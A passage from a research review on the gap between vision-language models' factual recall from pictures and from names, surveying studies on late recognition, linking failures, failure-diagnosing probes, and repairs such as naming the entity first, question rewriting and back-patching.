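None of these tasks requires a stored fact. The recall gap includes only entities that the model can name, so a missing name cannot explain the gap. But a model that can name Robin Williams on request may not form his name internally when the question is about his spouse, or may form it too late. If the model depends on words in this way, that dependence would explain why late recognition matters.

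Shahgir and colleagues give an example of such a delay in Gemma-3-12B. They applied the logit lens to an image token from a photo of the singer Jungkook. Up to about layer 30, the lens gave unrelated words. "Jungkook" appeared at about layer 34, followed in the deepest layers by "BTS", the name of his band. But Gemma-3-12B is the model that lost no recall when given pictures instead of names. Either it recalls facts before the name becomes readable as a word, or the logit lens misses earlier forms of the name, which Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

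*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) found a similar weakness with pictures of text. The models received a passage as an image and answered questions about it. Shi counted only questions whose answer appeared word for word in the model's own transcript of the image. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 66.4% correctly from its transcript and 55.7% from the image, a difference of 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.6). The difference was about 11 to 14 points across four Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On 90 questions, the difference was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 (2026) and zero for Gemini 4 (2026), which reasons before it answers.

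Shi also blocked access to the passage layer by layer. Qwen3-VL-8B took information from the image in layers 14 to 30 of 36, and from ordinary text in layers 12 to 28. The words in the image became readable with the logit lens only from layer 24, and 81% of the information the model took from the image was transferred before those words were clearly readable. The model therefore reads images and text at about the same depth, but most of the information it takes from the image is not yet in the form of words.

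The answers in this test are in the passage, so the model does not need to look up a stored fact. Ashok and colleagues' test with handwritten digits also showed a large loss without any question about a stored fact. Dependence on words would explain both results, but missed fact-lookup layers alone would not. Linking failures could still have a separate cause.

### When the text contradicts a stored fact

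Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. The prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then present the tower by name or picture and ask where it is. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families (both 2025) and the Ministral 3 family. For each model, they kept only cases where it could name the entity from its picture and could recall the fact from both the name and the picture when the prompt didn't contradict it.

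The models often followed the false statement when the question named the entity, but gave the stored answer more often when the question showed a picture. For the locations of buildings, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer in 2% of cases with names and 83% with pictures. For the artists of artworks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it in 4% of cases with names and 52% with pictures. The difference was small or absent for some kinds of fact, such as birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference for any kind of fact.

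Paraselli and colleagues traced this to the MLP sublayers at the entity's tokens. When they switched off five consecutive sublayers there, answers moved strongly towards the false statement for pictures but much less for names. The early sublayers had the largest effect in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they instead stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the model shifted towards the stored answer, but this shift largely disappeared when they restored the normal MLP outputs. Blocking attention in the same way changed little for pictures.

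They conclude that a name lets the model detect the contradiction early enough to suppress the stored fact, whereas it identifies the entity in a picture too late to do so. As evidence, they back-patched image-token vectors from the second half of the network into the first layer, and the share of answers that gave the stored fact fell to near the level for names. However, vectors from late layers may also be unsuitable for the early MLP sublayers and stop them from retrieving the fact. The model would then follow the false statement because it had no other answer available.

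If the early MLP sublayers push Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the stored answer, they must already be retrieving something about the entity from its picture. This agrees with the tracing results of Venhoff and colleagues for the same two models. "Slow" therefore cannot mean here that the picture misses the early lookup. Instead, the match between the picture and the name in the false statement seems to come too late.

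Two further results suggest this mismatch matters more than time. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, so it read "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question showed the same picture, the three models they tested gave the stored answer less often, at close to the rate for names in the original test. Both pictures should take equally long to resolve, so slowness alone should have prevented the match. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect.

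The models were also asked to write down the entity's name and some reasoning before answering, so the name was available from the first layer when they wrote the answer. Stored answers were still more common with pictures, by 27 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 in Gemma-3-12B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. The picture remained in the input and may have continued to bring up the stored fact.

The study therefore supports the idea that early image tokens differ in form from words. It does not measure the recall gap, because the researchers removed every linking failure before the experiment.

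### Questions that leave out the name

A picture question also refers to the entity only indirectly, which could make it harder even if the model processes pictures perfectly well.

The indirect wording of the question is probably not the main problem. Venhoff and colleagues gave the backbone the same indirect question after the name, and the LLaVA models still did much worse. Nikankin and colleagues also kept the wording almost constant. Their text version was "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play?", and the image version replaced only the first sentence with a photo. All three models were still less accurate with photos.

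But both text versions contain the name, so the model never has to work out who the question is about. A stricter control would describe the entity without naming it, for example as "the actor who voiced the genie in Disney's *Aladdin*". The recall gap could then be split into two parts:

$$A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{picture}} = (A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{description}}) + (A_{\text{description}} - A_{\text{picture}})$$

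The drop in accuracy from names to descriptions is the effect of having to identify the entity, and the further drop from descriptions to pictures is the effect of having to do so from a picture. If a model scored 45% with names, 35% with descriptions and 28% with pictures, having to identify the entity would account for 10 of the 17 points lost. The comparison would have to include only entities that the model can name from both the description and the picture, and the descriptions must not reveal the answer.

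The comparisons of names and pictures by Cohen, Venhoff, Ashok, Nikankin and their colleagues do not include such descriptions, so they do not show how much of the gap indirect reference explains. Models are known to have difficulty with two-step questions in text, which suggests that it could explain a substantial share. But Gemma 3 answered as well from pictures as from names, so having to identify the entity does not always reduce accuracy.

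Indirect reference is compatible with late recognition, since late recognition is one explanation of why two-step questions are hard. But if indirect reference accounted for most of the gap, the cause would be a general weakness of language models rather than something specific to pictures.

### Spoken names

Speech can also help separate these explanations, because a spoken name refers to the entity directly but does not reach the model as written words. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They converted Meng and colleagues' factual statements into synthetic speech, kept those that the model completed correctly, and repeated the original tracing experiment with written and spoken prompts.

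With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like its text-only backbone, with strong effects at the name tokens. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained at the name in both the MLP and attention sublayers. Spoken prompts thus seem to activate the usual recall process less strongly, even though they name the entity. This suggests that the problem is not specific to images and that indirect reference is not its only cause.

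The evidence is limited because weaker effects in the tracing do not necessarily mean that the model recalls fewer facts. A spoken name is spread over many short sound tokens, so restoring one of them may recover little even if the model recalls facts well from the whole name. The synthetic speech was also imperfect, or at least hard to understand: a speech recogniser got 19% of the words wrong. Modica and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that in deeper layers the vectors for speech and text may point in similar directions but still differ in length. A spoken name's vector could then have the right direction but be too short or too long for the layers that look up facts.

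## Telling a failed link from a missed recognition or a missing fact

When a model answers a picture question wrongly, it may have mistaken the entity for another one, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have recognized the entity and known the fact but failed to connect them. Most of the experiments so far discard questions in advance to exclude the first two cases. To find out why a model fails in ordinary use, researchers have to sort its failures into these three cases, and the result depends heavily on how they test recognition.

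### Sorting failures with a decision tree

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed a decision tree that sorts picture questions by putting further questions to the model. For the photo of Robin Williams and the question about his spouse, it would work as follows:

1. Does the model recognise him? The researchers test this with yes/no questions that also include wrong names. They might ask whether the photo shows Robin Williams, and then whether it shows some other actor. If the model fails, the item counts as an unrecognised entity.
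2. If the model recognises him, does it answer the picture question? If it gives the right name, the item counts as a success.
3. If it gives a wrong answer, does it answer correctly once the question contains his name? If so, the item is a linking failure. If not, the researchers assume that the model does not know the fact.

Another branch covers pictures too poor to show the entity. The researchers made these by degrading pictures of entities the model had recognised, so they left these pictures out when counting how often each outcome occurs.

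They applied the tree to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (2024) and to three models from 2025, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The items came from PopVQA, the dataset of Cohen and colleagues, and from iNaturalist, a collection of species photos. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the four models.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
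| Linking failure | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Missing fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Success | up to 34.9% (Gemma) | up to 20.8% (Llama) |

Missing facts are usually the largest class, but linking failures make up at least 13% of items for every model on both datasets. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, is newer than any model in the three comparisons that hold recognition constant. Linking failures, as the tree defines them, therefore still occur in newer models.

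Whether an item is labelled a linking failure or a missing fact depends on the answer to a single further question. That question is asked only once, in one wording, so a model that knows whom Williams married may still get it wrong, and the item then counts as a missing fact. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their labels as practical diagnoses rather than established causes.

### How many known facts the models miss

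The share of linking failures looks fairly small because the total includes items on which a linking failure is impossible, since the model doesn't recognise the entity or doesn't know the fact. It is more informative to ask how many of the facts that a model can supply when given the name it misses when given only the picture. Let $S$ be the share of successes and $L$ the share of linking failures. If the model would also have answered the successes correctly from the name, then

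$$\text{share of known facts missed} = \frac{L}{S + L}$$

For Gemma-3-12B on PopVQA, $S$ is 34.9% and $L$ is between 14.4 and 21.0%, so the model misses between 29 and 38% of the facts it knows. No other model had a higher $S$, and none had an $L$ below 14.4%, so all four models miss at least 29%. The same reasoning gives at least 38% on iNaturalist.

Venhoff and colleagues measured much smaller losses in three of the same models, from zero in Gemma-3-12B to 14% in Llama-3.2-Vision-11B.

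One reason is that their figures are net, so questions answered correctly only from the picture offset those answered correctly only from the name. The tree includes the name question only after a failure, so it can't identify questions that a model answers correctly only from the picture. In the test by Venhoff and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with names and 40% with pictures. If 16 of every 100 questions had been right only from the name and another 16 only from the picture, the net loss would still be zero, but the formula above would give 29% (16 divided by 56). The model would then have been right on just one version of 32% of the questions, which seems high. The net figures probably explain only part of the difference, and the recognition test may well explain much of the rest.

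### Confirming a name and producing one

It is much easier for a model to answer a yes/no question about whether a given name fits than to produce the name itself. Qwen2-VL could name about 20% of the entities in PopVQA when Cohen and colleagues asked it to. Under the yes/no test, all four models in the decision-tree study recognised at least 77% of the PopVQA items. That study used newer models and a selection of the data, which may explain some of the increase, but the easier test probably explains most of it.

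Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether a photo shows the singer Jungkook, and no when asked whether it shows someone else, but cannot name him unprompted. It gives a wrong answer when asked which band the person in the photo belongs to, but answers "BTS" when the question contains his name. This is a linking failure in the decision tree. Cohen and colleagues would have excluded the photo because the model could not name its subject.

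This case can reasonably be classed as either a linking failure or a recognition failure. The model has enough visual information to tell Jungkook from other people, and it has stored the fact about him, so something between the two has failed. But the failed step is the one from his face to his name, which most of the other studies count as part of recognition. A decision tree that uses yes/no questions therefore counts some recognition failures as linking failures.

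The problem may be worse for species. The researchers point out that a model can pass the recognition check even though it represents the entity too coarsely to answer the question. For example, it might confirm that a photo shows a particular warbler species because it recognizes the bird as a warbler, and then fail a question about that species' range.

### When models reason first

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* reaches a very different conclusion about where models fail. The researchers tested four VLMs that reason at length before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The 1,257 questions came from ViQuAE, a benchmark of knowledge questions about entities shown in pictures. For every wrong answer, another language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the reasoning and judged whether the VLM had mistaken the entity for another.

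On average, 76.3% of the errors were such misrecognitions. When given the entity's name instead of its picture, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 65% of all errors came from misrecognition on questions the model could answer from the entity's name.

In the remaining 24% or so of errors, the reasoning did not misidentify the entity, but the answer was still wrong. The researchers did not repeat these questions using the entity's name, so they could not separate linking failures from missing facts. Linking failures therefore make up at most about a quarter of the errors, and the true share may be much smaller.

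Unrecognised entities account for a much smaller share of failures in the decision tree. Even if the model with the most unrecognised entities also had the fewest linking failures and missing facts, unrecognised entities would make up only 31% of its failures on PopVQA and 29% on iNaturalist. The two studies differ in their recognition tests, their questions and their use of reasoning, and each difference could increase the share of failures due to misrecognition.

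The recognition test may have the largest effect. A model that reasons in writing has to name the entity itself, so the judge in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* is in effect applying a free-naming test, which many items that pass a yes/no test would fail. The judge also tests the same run that produced the wrong answer, which avoids a weakness of studies that check recognition separately. If every linking failure in the decision tree were a failure to name the entity, misrecognition would account for at most 54% of the failures on PopVQA. Reaching 76% would also require reclassifying some missing-fact failures as misrecognition, which is possible because a model can be unable to name an entity and also not know the fact.

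The two tests differ in how often the models know the answer. On PopVQA, adding the name corrected only 28 to 36% of the failures on recognised entities, compared with 84.9% of the misrecognitions on ViQuAE. These are different kinds of failure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that missing facts are much rarer in the ViQuAE test. If a model knows nearly all the facts in a test, most of its errors must have other causes. The ViQuAE questions may be easier, or the newer models may know more. Reasoning may also help them retrieve facts they would miss if they answered immediately.

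Reasoning has a more direct effect on linking failures. Once a model has written "this is Robin Williams", it can look up his spouse much as it would if the question had named him. If it writes the name of another actor, reasoning only leads it to that actor's spouse. Reasoning could therefore reduce a model's linking failures on the same questions, and misrecognition would then make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

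So the two results are compatible. Linking failures are common in models that answer immediately, though a yes/no test probably overstates how common. When models reason first, the larger problem on ViQuAE is finding the right name. To measure how much each difference matters, researchers would have to run one model on one set of questions, with and without reasoning, and apply both recognition tests, which neither study did.

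### How often models can name what they see

Recent models of moderate size still have difficulty with free naming. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* reports scores for two reasoning models on three sets of questions that ask only for the entity's name, such as "What is the name of the landmark in this image?" Each score is an average over eight attempts.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
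| WorldVQA | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| SimpleVQA | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| ViQuAE | 36.6% | 41.6% |

The choice of benchmark affects these scores more than the difference in size between the two models. The larger model scores 3 points higher than the smaller one on WorldVQA, but its SimpleVQA score is more than double its WorldVQA score. The share of entities a model "recognises" therefore means little without the name of the test. Both models are small by current standards, so these scores do not show how well the largest models recognise entities.

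Recognition can also vary between attempts by the same model on the same picture. The researchers found many pictures whose subject a model named correctly in only some of eight attempts. For each, they examined a failed attempt to see where the reasoning went wrong. In one example, a model given an aerial photo of a campus with a large white dome describes the brick buildings and lawns, then identifies the campus as the University of Northern Iowa. In a successful attempt, it recognises the dome as the Carrier Dome and correctly names Syracuse University.

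To test whether such details make the difference, they inserted a sentence into the failed reasoning, either a distinctive clue or a general description of the picture, and let the model continue. GPT-6.1 Sol proposed the clues, and GPT-6 Luna checked that each clue was visible, did not give away the answer, and was enough to identify the entity without the picture.

| Where the sentence was inserted | Clue | General description |
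|---|---|---|
| Just before the model's first wrong suggestion | +13.3 | +2.1 |
| Just after it | +7.2 | −0.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the model continue without an added sentence. A clue raised accuracy for all four models in both positions.

The models had named these entities correctly at least once, so their failures were not due to a complete lack of knowledge. Some misrecognitions may therefore resemble linking failures, in that the model has stored what it needs but the picture does not reliably bring it up. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because a clue may also tell the model about a detail it had not seen. When used to sort failures, a free-naming test with one attempt will count some entities as unrecognised that the model could name on another attempt, whereas a yes/no test errs in the opposite direction.

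The researchers also trained the two Qwen3.5 models to look for clues, using only questions that ask for a name. On average, naming improved by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger, and accuracy on factual questions about pictures improved by 2.0 and 1.6 points. The gains are small, but if recognition was limiting the models' factual answers, one would expect those answers to improve about as much as naming, even without training on factual questions.

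### Detecting failures from internal states

All these methods require further questions to the model, and usually the correct answer. A system in use has neither, so it would help if the model's internal state showed that a link had failed. Ashok and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Vicuna-7B (2023). They trained a linear probe on the vector at the final position after layer 20 to distinguish successful answers to picture questions from linking failures.

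For comparison, they flagged answers whose *perplexity* was above a threshold. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities. The table shows how often each method was right. The first column gives the result of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Dataset | More common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.46% | 54.97% | 99.34% |
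| CIFAR-100 (everyday things) | 64.01% | 64.98% | 98.07% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 66.47% | 67.66% | 94.61% |
| Landmarks | 52.80% | 68.32% | 92.55% |
| OK-VQA | 51.34% | 60.16% | 64.32% |

The probe was right 92.55 to 99.34% of the time on their own four datasets. These contain only questions that had passed the filters, so this test included no misrecognised entities or missing facts.

The researchers paired each question with five pictures of the same entity and counted every pair as a separate item, which may have made the task even easier. If copies of a question ended up in both training and test data, the probe could have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the link between picture and fact. This would not be difficult, because the vector at the final position contains information about the question.

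OK-VQA, a benchmark of picture questions that require general knowledge, is a harder test. The researchers applied a probe trained on CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Landmarks to it without retraining. They also did not filter the questions, so the probe had to predict wrong answers of every kind, including those caused by misrecognition, missing facts or poor reasoning. It was right 64.32% of the time, about 4 points more often than perplexity. The experiment does not show whether the drop from over 92% came from the new material, the broader task or both.

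### What a warning is worth

A system can use such a probe to decide when not to answer. Ashok and colleagues measured the benefit with *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. They tested the probe on each dataset after training it on the other three. They also tried averaging the probe's prediction with one based on perplexity. Each cell gives coverage, then risk, in percent.

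| Dataset | Perplexity | Probe | Combined | Coverage gained by combining (points) | Same, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 43.52 / 22.86 | 52.41 / 23.22 | 52.12 / 22.33 | 8.60 | 19.76% |
| Food-101 | 56.78 / 15.85 | 59.18 / 16.83 | 60.38 / 15.90 | 3.60 | 6.34% |
| Landmarks | 51.92 / 29.42 | 54.28 / 31.12 | 53.78 / 29.33 | 1.86 | 3.58% |
| OK-VQA | 57.97 / 42.08 | 66.58 / 39.23 | 59.02 / 41.53 | 1.05 | 1.81% |

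In their abstract, Ashok and colleagues state that the probes increase coverage by 7.87% and reduce risk by 0.9%, and they call both changes absolute. Their own results show that both are relative. On CIFAR-100, for example, coverage rises from 43.52 to 52.12%, which is 8.60 percentage points or 19.76% of the original value. The average of the four relative gains is 7.87%, while the average gain in percentage points is only 3.8. In the same way, risk falls by about 0.3 points on average, not 0.9. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the gain in coverage as 10.4%, which matches neither average.)

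CIFAR-100 accounts for more than half of the total gain in points. On Landmarks, whose entities are closest to those in PopVQA, the combined method answers about 2 more questions in 100 at almost the same risk. The probe alone covers more questions than perplexity on all four datasets, but it also makes a higher share of errors on the first three, so it isn't clearly better there.

On OK-VQA, the probe alone does better than the averages suggest. It raises coverage by 8.6 points and lowers risk by almost 3 points. Even so, of every 100 questions, the system would answer about 67 and get 26 of them wrong. Combining the probe with perplexity loses most of its benefit.

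### Knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing why

The researchers who built the decision tree also trained a probe for each decision in it, using only vectors available before the model starts to answer. They scored the probes with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the probe flags. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scores the percentage of cases that belong to the class, so the chance level differs between decisions.

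Whether the model recognised the entity was easier to predict than whether it would answer correctly. A probe on the last image token scored 86.7 at predicting recognition, averaged over the four models, against 74.5 for chance. For recognised entities, a probe on the last eight tokens of the prompt scored 62.7 at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, a common measure of confidence, scored only 30.0.

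Telling linking failures from missing facts was much harder. The best probe scored 53.5, where chance is 49.8, and the best measure of uncertainty taken after the model had answered scored 52.4. The probe on the image token averaged 33.2, far below chance, although an uninformative probe should score about the same as guessing. This is a reason not to read much into a difference from chance of less than 4 points.

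The weak result is compatible with the high accuracies that Ashok and colleagues report, because their probe separates right answers from wrong ones among facts that the model knows. The last probe in the tree receives only wrong answers and predicts whether giving the model the name would have corrected them. The tree's probe for correct answers is the closest match to theirs. It also did well compared with the model's own confidence, although PR-AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable.

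The cause of an error is harder to detect than the error itself, plausibly because a fact stored in a model's weights may leave no trace in the activations unless something retrieves it. Suppose a model gives the wrong spouse for two actors. Its weights store the first actor's spouse, but it fails to retrieve the fact from his photo. It never learned the second actor's spouse. In both runs, the right answer is absent from the vectors at the end of the prompt. Adding the actor's name to the question retrieves the fact if the model has learned it, so the tree can separate the two cases, while a probe on the original run may not be able to.

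The probes may also have been applied to the wrong layers. They used the final layer and the layers 4, 8 and 12 from the top, which all lie in about the last quarter of the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B. If a link fails in the early or middle layers, as the late-recognition account holds, signs of the failure may appear there and fade by the later layers.

The probes for factual decisions also work less well on a dataset they weren't trained on. When probes trained on PopVQA were tested on iNaturalist, the score for predicting correct answers fell from 62.7 to 51.9, and the score for separating linking failures from missing facts fell to 50.8. This limits their intended use, which is choosing a repair. A linking failure needs only the entity's name, while a missing fact has to come from an outside source.

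## Ways to close the gap

In a linking failure, the model can name the entity in the picture and recall the fact when given the name, but it doesn't connect the two. Most proposed repairs therefore try to turn the picture into something that works like a name. They change what the model writes, the question it receives, its internal vectors or its training. Other systems fetch facts from outside the model, which can produce the right answer without repairing the model.

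### Naming the entity before answering

The simplest fix is to change only the prompt, so that the model names who or what is in the picture before it answers. Once it has written "Robin Williams", for example, its early layers can use the name as they would if the question had included it.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this with *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They asked each VLM to write three or four sentences that described the image, identified the entity, summarised background knowledge about it and derived the answer. The backbone was already given the name, so it wrote only two or three sentences of background knowledge and reasoning. The backbone's gain is a rough measure of how much the writing helps when the model doesn't have to recognise the entity.

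The table shows accuracy without written reasoning, then with it. The last column is accuracy from the name minus accuracy from the picture, so a negative number means the VLM did better with the picture.

| Model (year) | From the name | From the picture | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (2024) | 41 → 46% | 23 → 28% | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (2024) | 41 → 45% | 24 → 30% | 17 → 15 |
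| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 30 → 35% | 19 → 18% | 11 → 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 44 → 45% | 28 → 37% | 16 → 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B (2024) | 68 → 72% | 56 → 71% | 12 → 1 |
| Pixtral-12B (2024) | 41 → 45% | 36 → 48% | 5 → −3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (2024) | 36 → 42% | 31 → 40% | 5 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 30 → 35% | 28 → 43% | 2 → −8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 49 → 52% | 53 → 56% | −4 → −4 |
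| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 75 → 79% | 71 → 77% | 4 → 2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 77 → 79% | 73 → 79% | 4 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 66 → 70% | 63 → 70% | 3 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 46 → 53% | 46 → 57% | 0 → −4 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 40 → 41% | 40 → 46% | 0 → −5 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names, so about half of the gain with pictures also appears when the model doesn't have to recognise anything. The average gap between names and pictures fell from 6.6 to 2.8 points.

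The backbone's gain has to be included when working out how much of the gap remains. Pixtral-12B scores 48% from pictures with reasoning, 7 points above its backbone's original score but only 3 points above the backbone's score with reasoning (45%). For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the remaining gap is 45 − 37 = 8 points, half of the original 16. (Venhoff and colleagues describe this as more than half, which is true only if the backbone's own gain of 1 point is left out.)

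The results for the smaller LLaVA models are less encouraging. LLaVA-MORE and its backbone both gained 5 points, so the gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 1 point while its backbone gained 5. Venhoff and colleagues note that reasoning often made this model's responses less structured, so some of the loss may come from not following the required answer format.

LLaVA-MORE improved much less than it should have if late recognition were the only obstacle. It had named all these entities in a separate run, and Cohen and colleagues found that it answers far more questions correctly when given the name. Either its reasoning often left out the correct name, or the model wrote the name but used it poorly. Venhoff and colleagues do not report how often the correct name appeared in the reasoning, which would distinguish these explanations.

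Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, gained 15 points from written reasoning, although it had been only 2 points behind its backbone. The 2 points are a net figure, so the model may have had many linking failures, offset by questions that it could answer only from the picture. Reasoning could then have fixed the failures without losing the other correct answers. Describing the picture may also have brought out useful clues, such as a building's style. To see how much of the gain comes from the name, researchers could give the VLM both the picture and the name and ask for the same written reasoning.

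The improvement also doesn't show that late recognition causes the gap. Writing the name would help just as well if the picture gave too weak a signal, if the model could retrieve the stored fact only from words, or if it had trouble with any question that leaves the name out.

### Objections to naming first

Ashok and colleagues argued in 2025 that naming the entity first is not a full solution. Some of their arguments apply less to models that reason by default.

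One objection is that every additional word requires further passes through the network. In an example from Venhoff and colleagues' prompt, the model writes 33 words about the Eiffel Tower before answering "1889". A model that reasons by default already does most of this extra computation, and a name adds only a few tokens. But some developers switch reasoning off, as Li and colleagues did in their 2026 retrieval system, which reads the model's internal state at the point where the answer begins.

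Ashok and colleagues also point out that a model may not name the relevant object. In a photo of ten dinner guests, a general description could easily omit the guest that the question is about. In their view, LLaVA makes this worse because it encodes the picture without using the question. This is a serious problem for systems that caption a picture before receiving the question. A reasoning model has the question in its input as it writes and can use the image tokens again for each new word. It may still write the wrong name, the main source of error in the reasoning models tested in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*.

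Another objection is that VLMs give more weight to text when text and image disagree, according to earlier research cited by Ashok and colleagues. A model that relies on text for its facts would then tend to follow a wrong caption over a clear photo. The misleading text can also come from the model's own reasoning. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, a helpful clue raised accuracy about half as much when it came after the model's first wrong suggestion as when it came before.

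Paraselli and colleagues found that pictures still biased models towards stored facts even after the models had written down the entity's name. Naming the entity therefore doesn't make a question about a picture fully equivalent to one about a name.

Ashok and colleagues add that models learn little from text about some visual matters, such as spatial relations, so a model that can use pictures only through words will handle these matters poorly. This is less of a problem for questions about spouses and birthplaces, which text can answer.

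The little evidence from newer models favours having the model name the entity before it answers. Gemini 4 (2026), which reasons before answering, showed no loss on pictures of text in Shi's small test, but that test did not involve stored facts.

### Putting the name into the question

A system can ask the model what the picture shows, insert the answer into the question and ask again, instead of relying on the model's reasoning. "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" becomes "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" This repairs the link between recognizing the entity and recalling facts about it, but it doesn't improve recognition.

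When the model guesses the entity correctly, the rewritten question is the same as the name question. The recall gap therefore also estimates how much rewriting would raise accuracy for entities the model can name. For LLaVA-1.5-7B in the PopVQA tests by Cohen and colleagues, accuracy would rise by 17.7 points, from 27.6% to 45.3%. But the model could name only 6% of the entities in the dataset. If wrong guesses didn't change accuracy, the gain over the whole dataset would be about 1 point (6% of 17.7). Qwen2-VL could name 20% of the entities but had a gap of only 4.3 points, so its overall gain would also be about 1 point. On difficult pictures, recognition has to improve before better linking can help much.

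The experiment in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* includes this repair, but combines it with much stronger help. The researchers used their probes to predict why a VLM would fail on each question. If the probes predicted success, they kept the original answer. Otherwise, they chose one of four repairs, had GPT-5 carry it out, and ran the VLM again:

| Predicted problem | What GPT-5 does |
|---|---|
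| Degraded picture | Generates a repaired version of the picture |
| Unrecognised entity | Identifies the entity and describes it briefly |
| Linking failure | Rewrites the question with the VLM's own guess at the name, adding no facts |
| Missing fact | Supplies short factual evidence relevant to the question |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points:

| Model (year) | PopVQA | iNaturalist (species) |
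|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 31.0 → 63.9% | 10.1 → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 31.5 → 62.3% | 4.8 → 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 30.1 → 64.3% | 6.3 → 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B (2024) | 21.9 → 55.1% | 12.1 → 45.5% |

Rewriting can explain only part of these gains. Linking failures made up at most 21.0% of the PopVQA items in the earlier classification, so even perfect rewriting could add only about 21 points, but the smallest total gain on PopVQA was 30.8 points. At least about 10 points must therefore have come from GPT-5's facts, identifications or repaired pictures. The researchers report that the supplied facts contributed the largest share in most settings.

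Rewriting probably contributes much less than this upper limit. The classification counted an entity as recognised if the VLM passed a yes/no test, but the repair required the VLM to produce the name itself. The probes also barely distinguished linking failures from missing facts. If they misclassified a linking failure as a missing fact, GPT-5 supplied the evidence, which would often correct the answer without repairing the link.

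That also makes it hard to judge how much the diagnosis contributes. The researchers compare the original answers with the answers after the chosen repair. Giving GPT-5's facts with every question might have worked just as well, and GPT-5 could presumably have answered many of the questions alone. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that GPT-5 adds cost and can make mistakes.

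Rewriting alone would take much less compute. It needs one run of the VLM to get the name and another to answer, and a simple template could often replace GPT-5. The main danger is that the VLM confidently gives the wrong name, because the rewritten question is then about someone else.

### Moving late vectors to earlier layers

Naming and rewriting both send the identity back to the first layer as words. Back-patching tries to do the same with the model's internal vectors, so it needs no name. For a question about a picture, researchers run the model twice and copy the vectors at the image tokens from a late layer of the first run into an earlier layer of the second.

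Suppose a 32-layer model identifies Robin Williams at layer 20. Normally, 12 layers remain to retrieve his spouse's name. If back-patching inserts the saved vectors at layer 5, 27 layers can process them, including some of the early layers that look up facts. Back-patching should therefore help whether the model has too few layers left or has already passed the layers it needs.

On two-hop questions in text, Biran and colleagues corrected 32 to 66% of the failed prompts this way, but they counted a prompt as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A deployed system would have to choose the layers without knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues therefore say their method is not yet practical, and expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective if the only aim is correct answers.

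Nikankin and colleagues copied the vectors of one, three or five neighbouring layers from the upper half of the network into the lower half, which raised accuracy on picture tasks by an average of 4.6 points. This is a more realistic measure of the gain, because it counts overall accuracy for the best choice of layers. Without one result, a gain of 17.8 points when Pixtral-12B (2024) judged the mood of a scene, the average would be about 3.7 points.

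The gains for factual recall were only 0.3 to 2.4 points, and even these may be overestimates. In the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B (2025), the search covers up to 575 pairs of layers, each with three window sizes. With so many combinations, some will raise accuracy slightly by chance, so the best one is likely to do worse on new questions.

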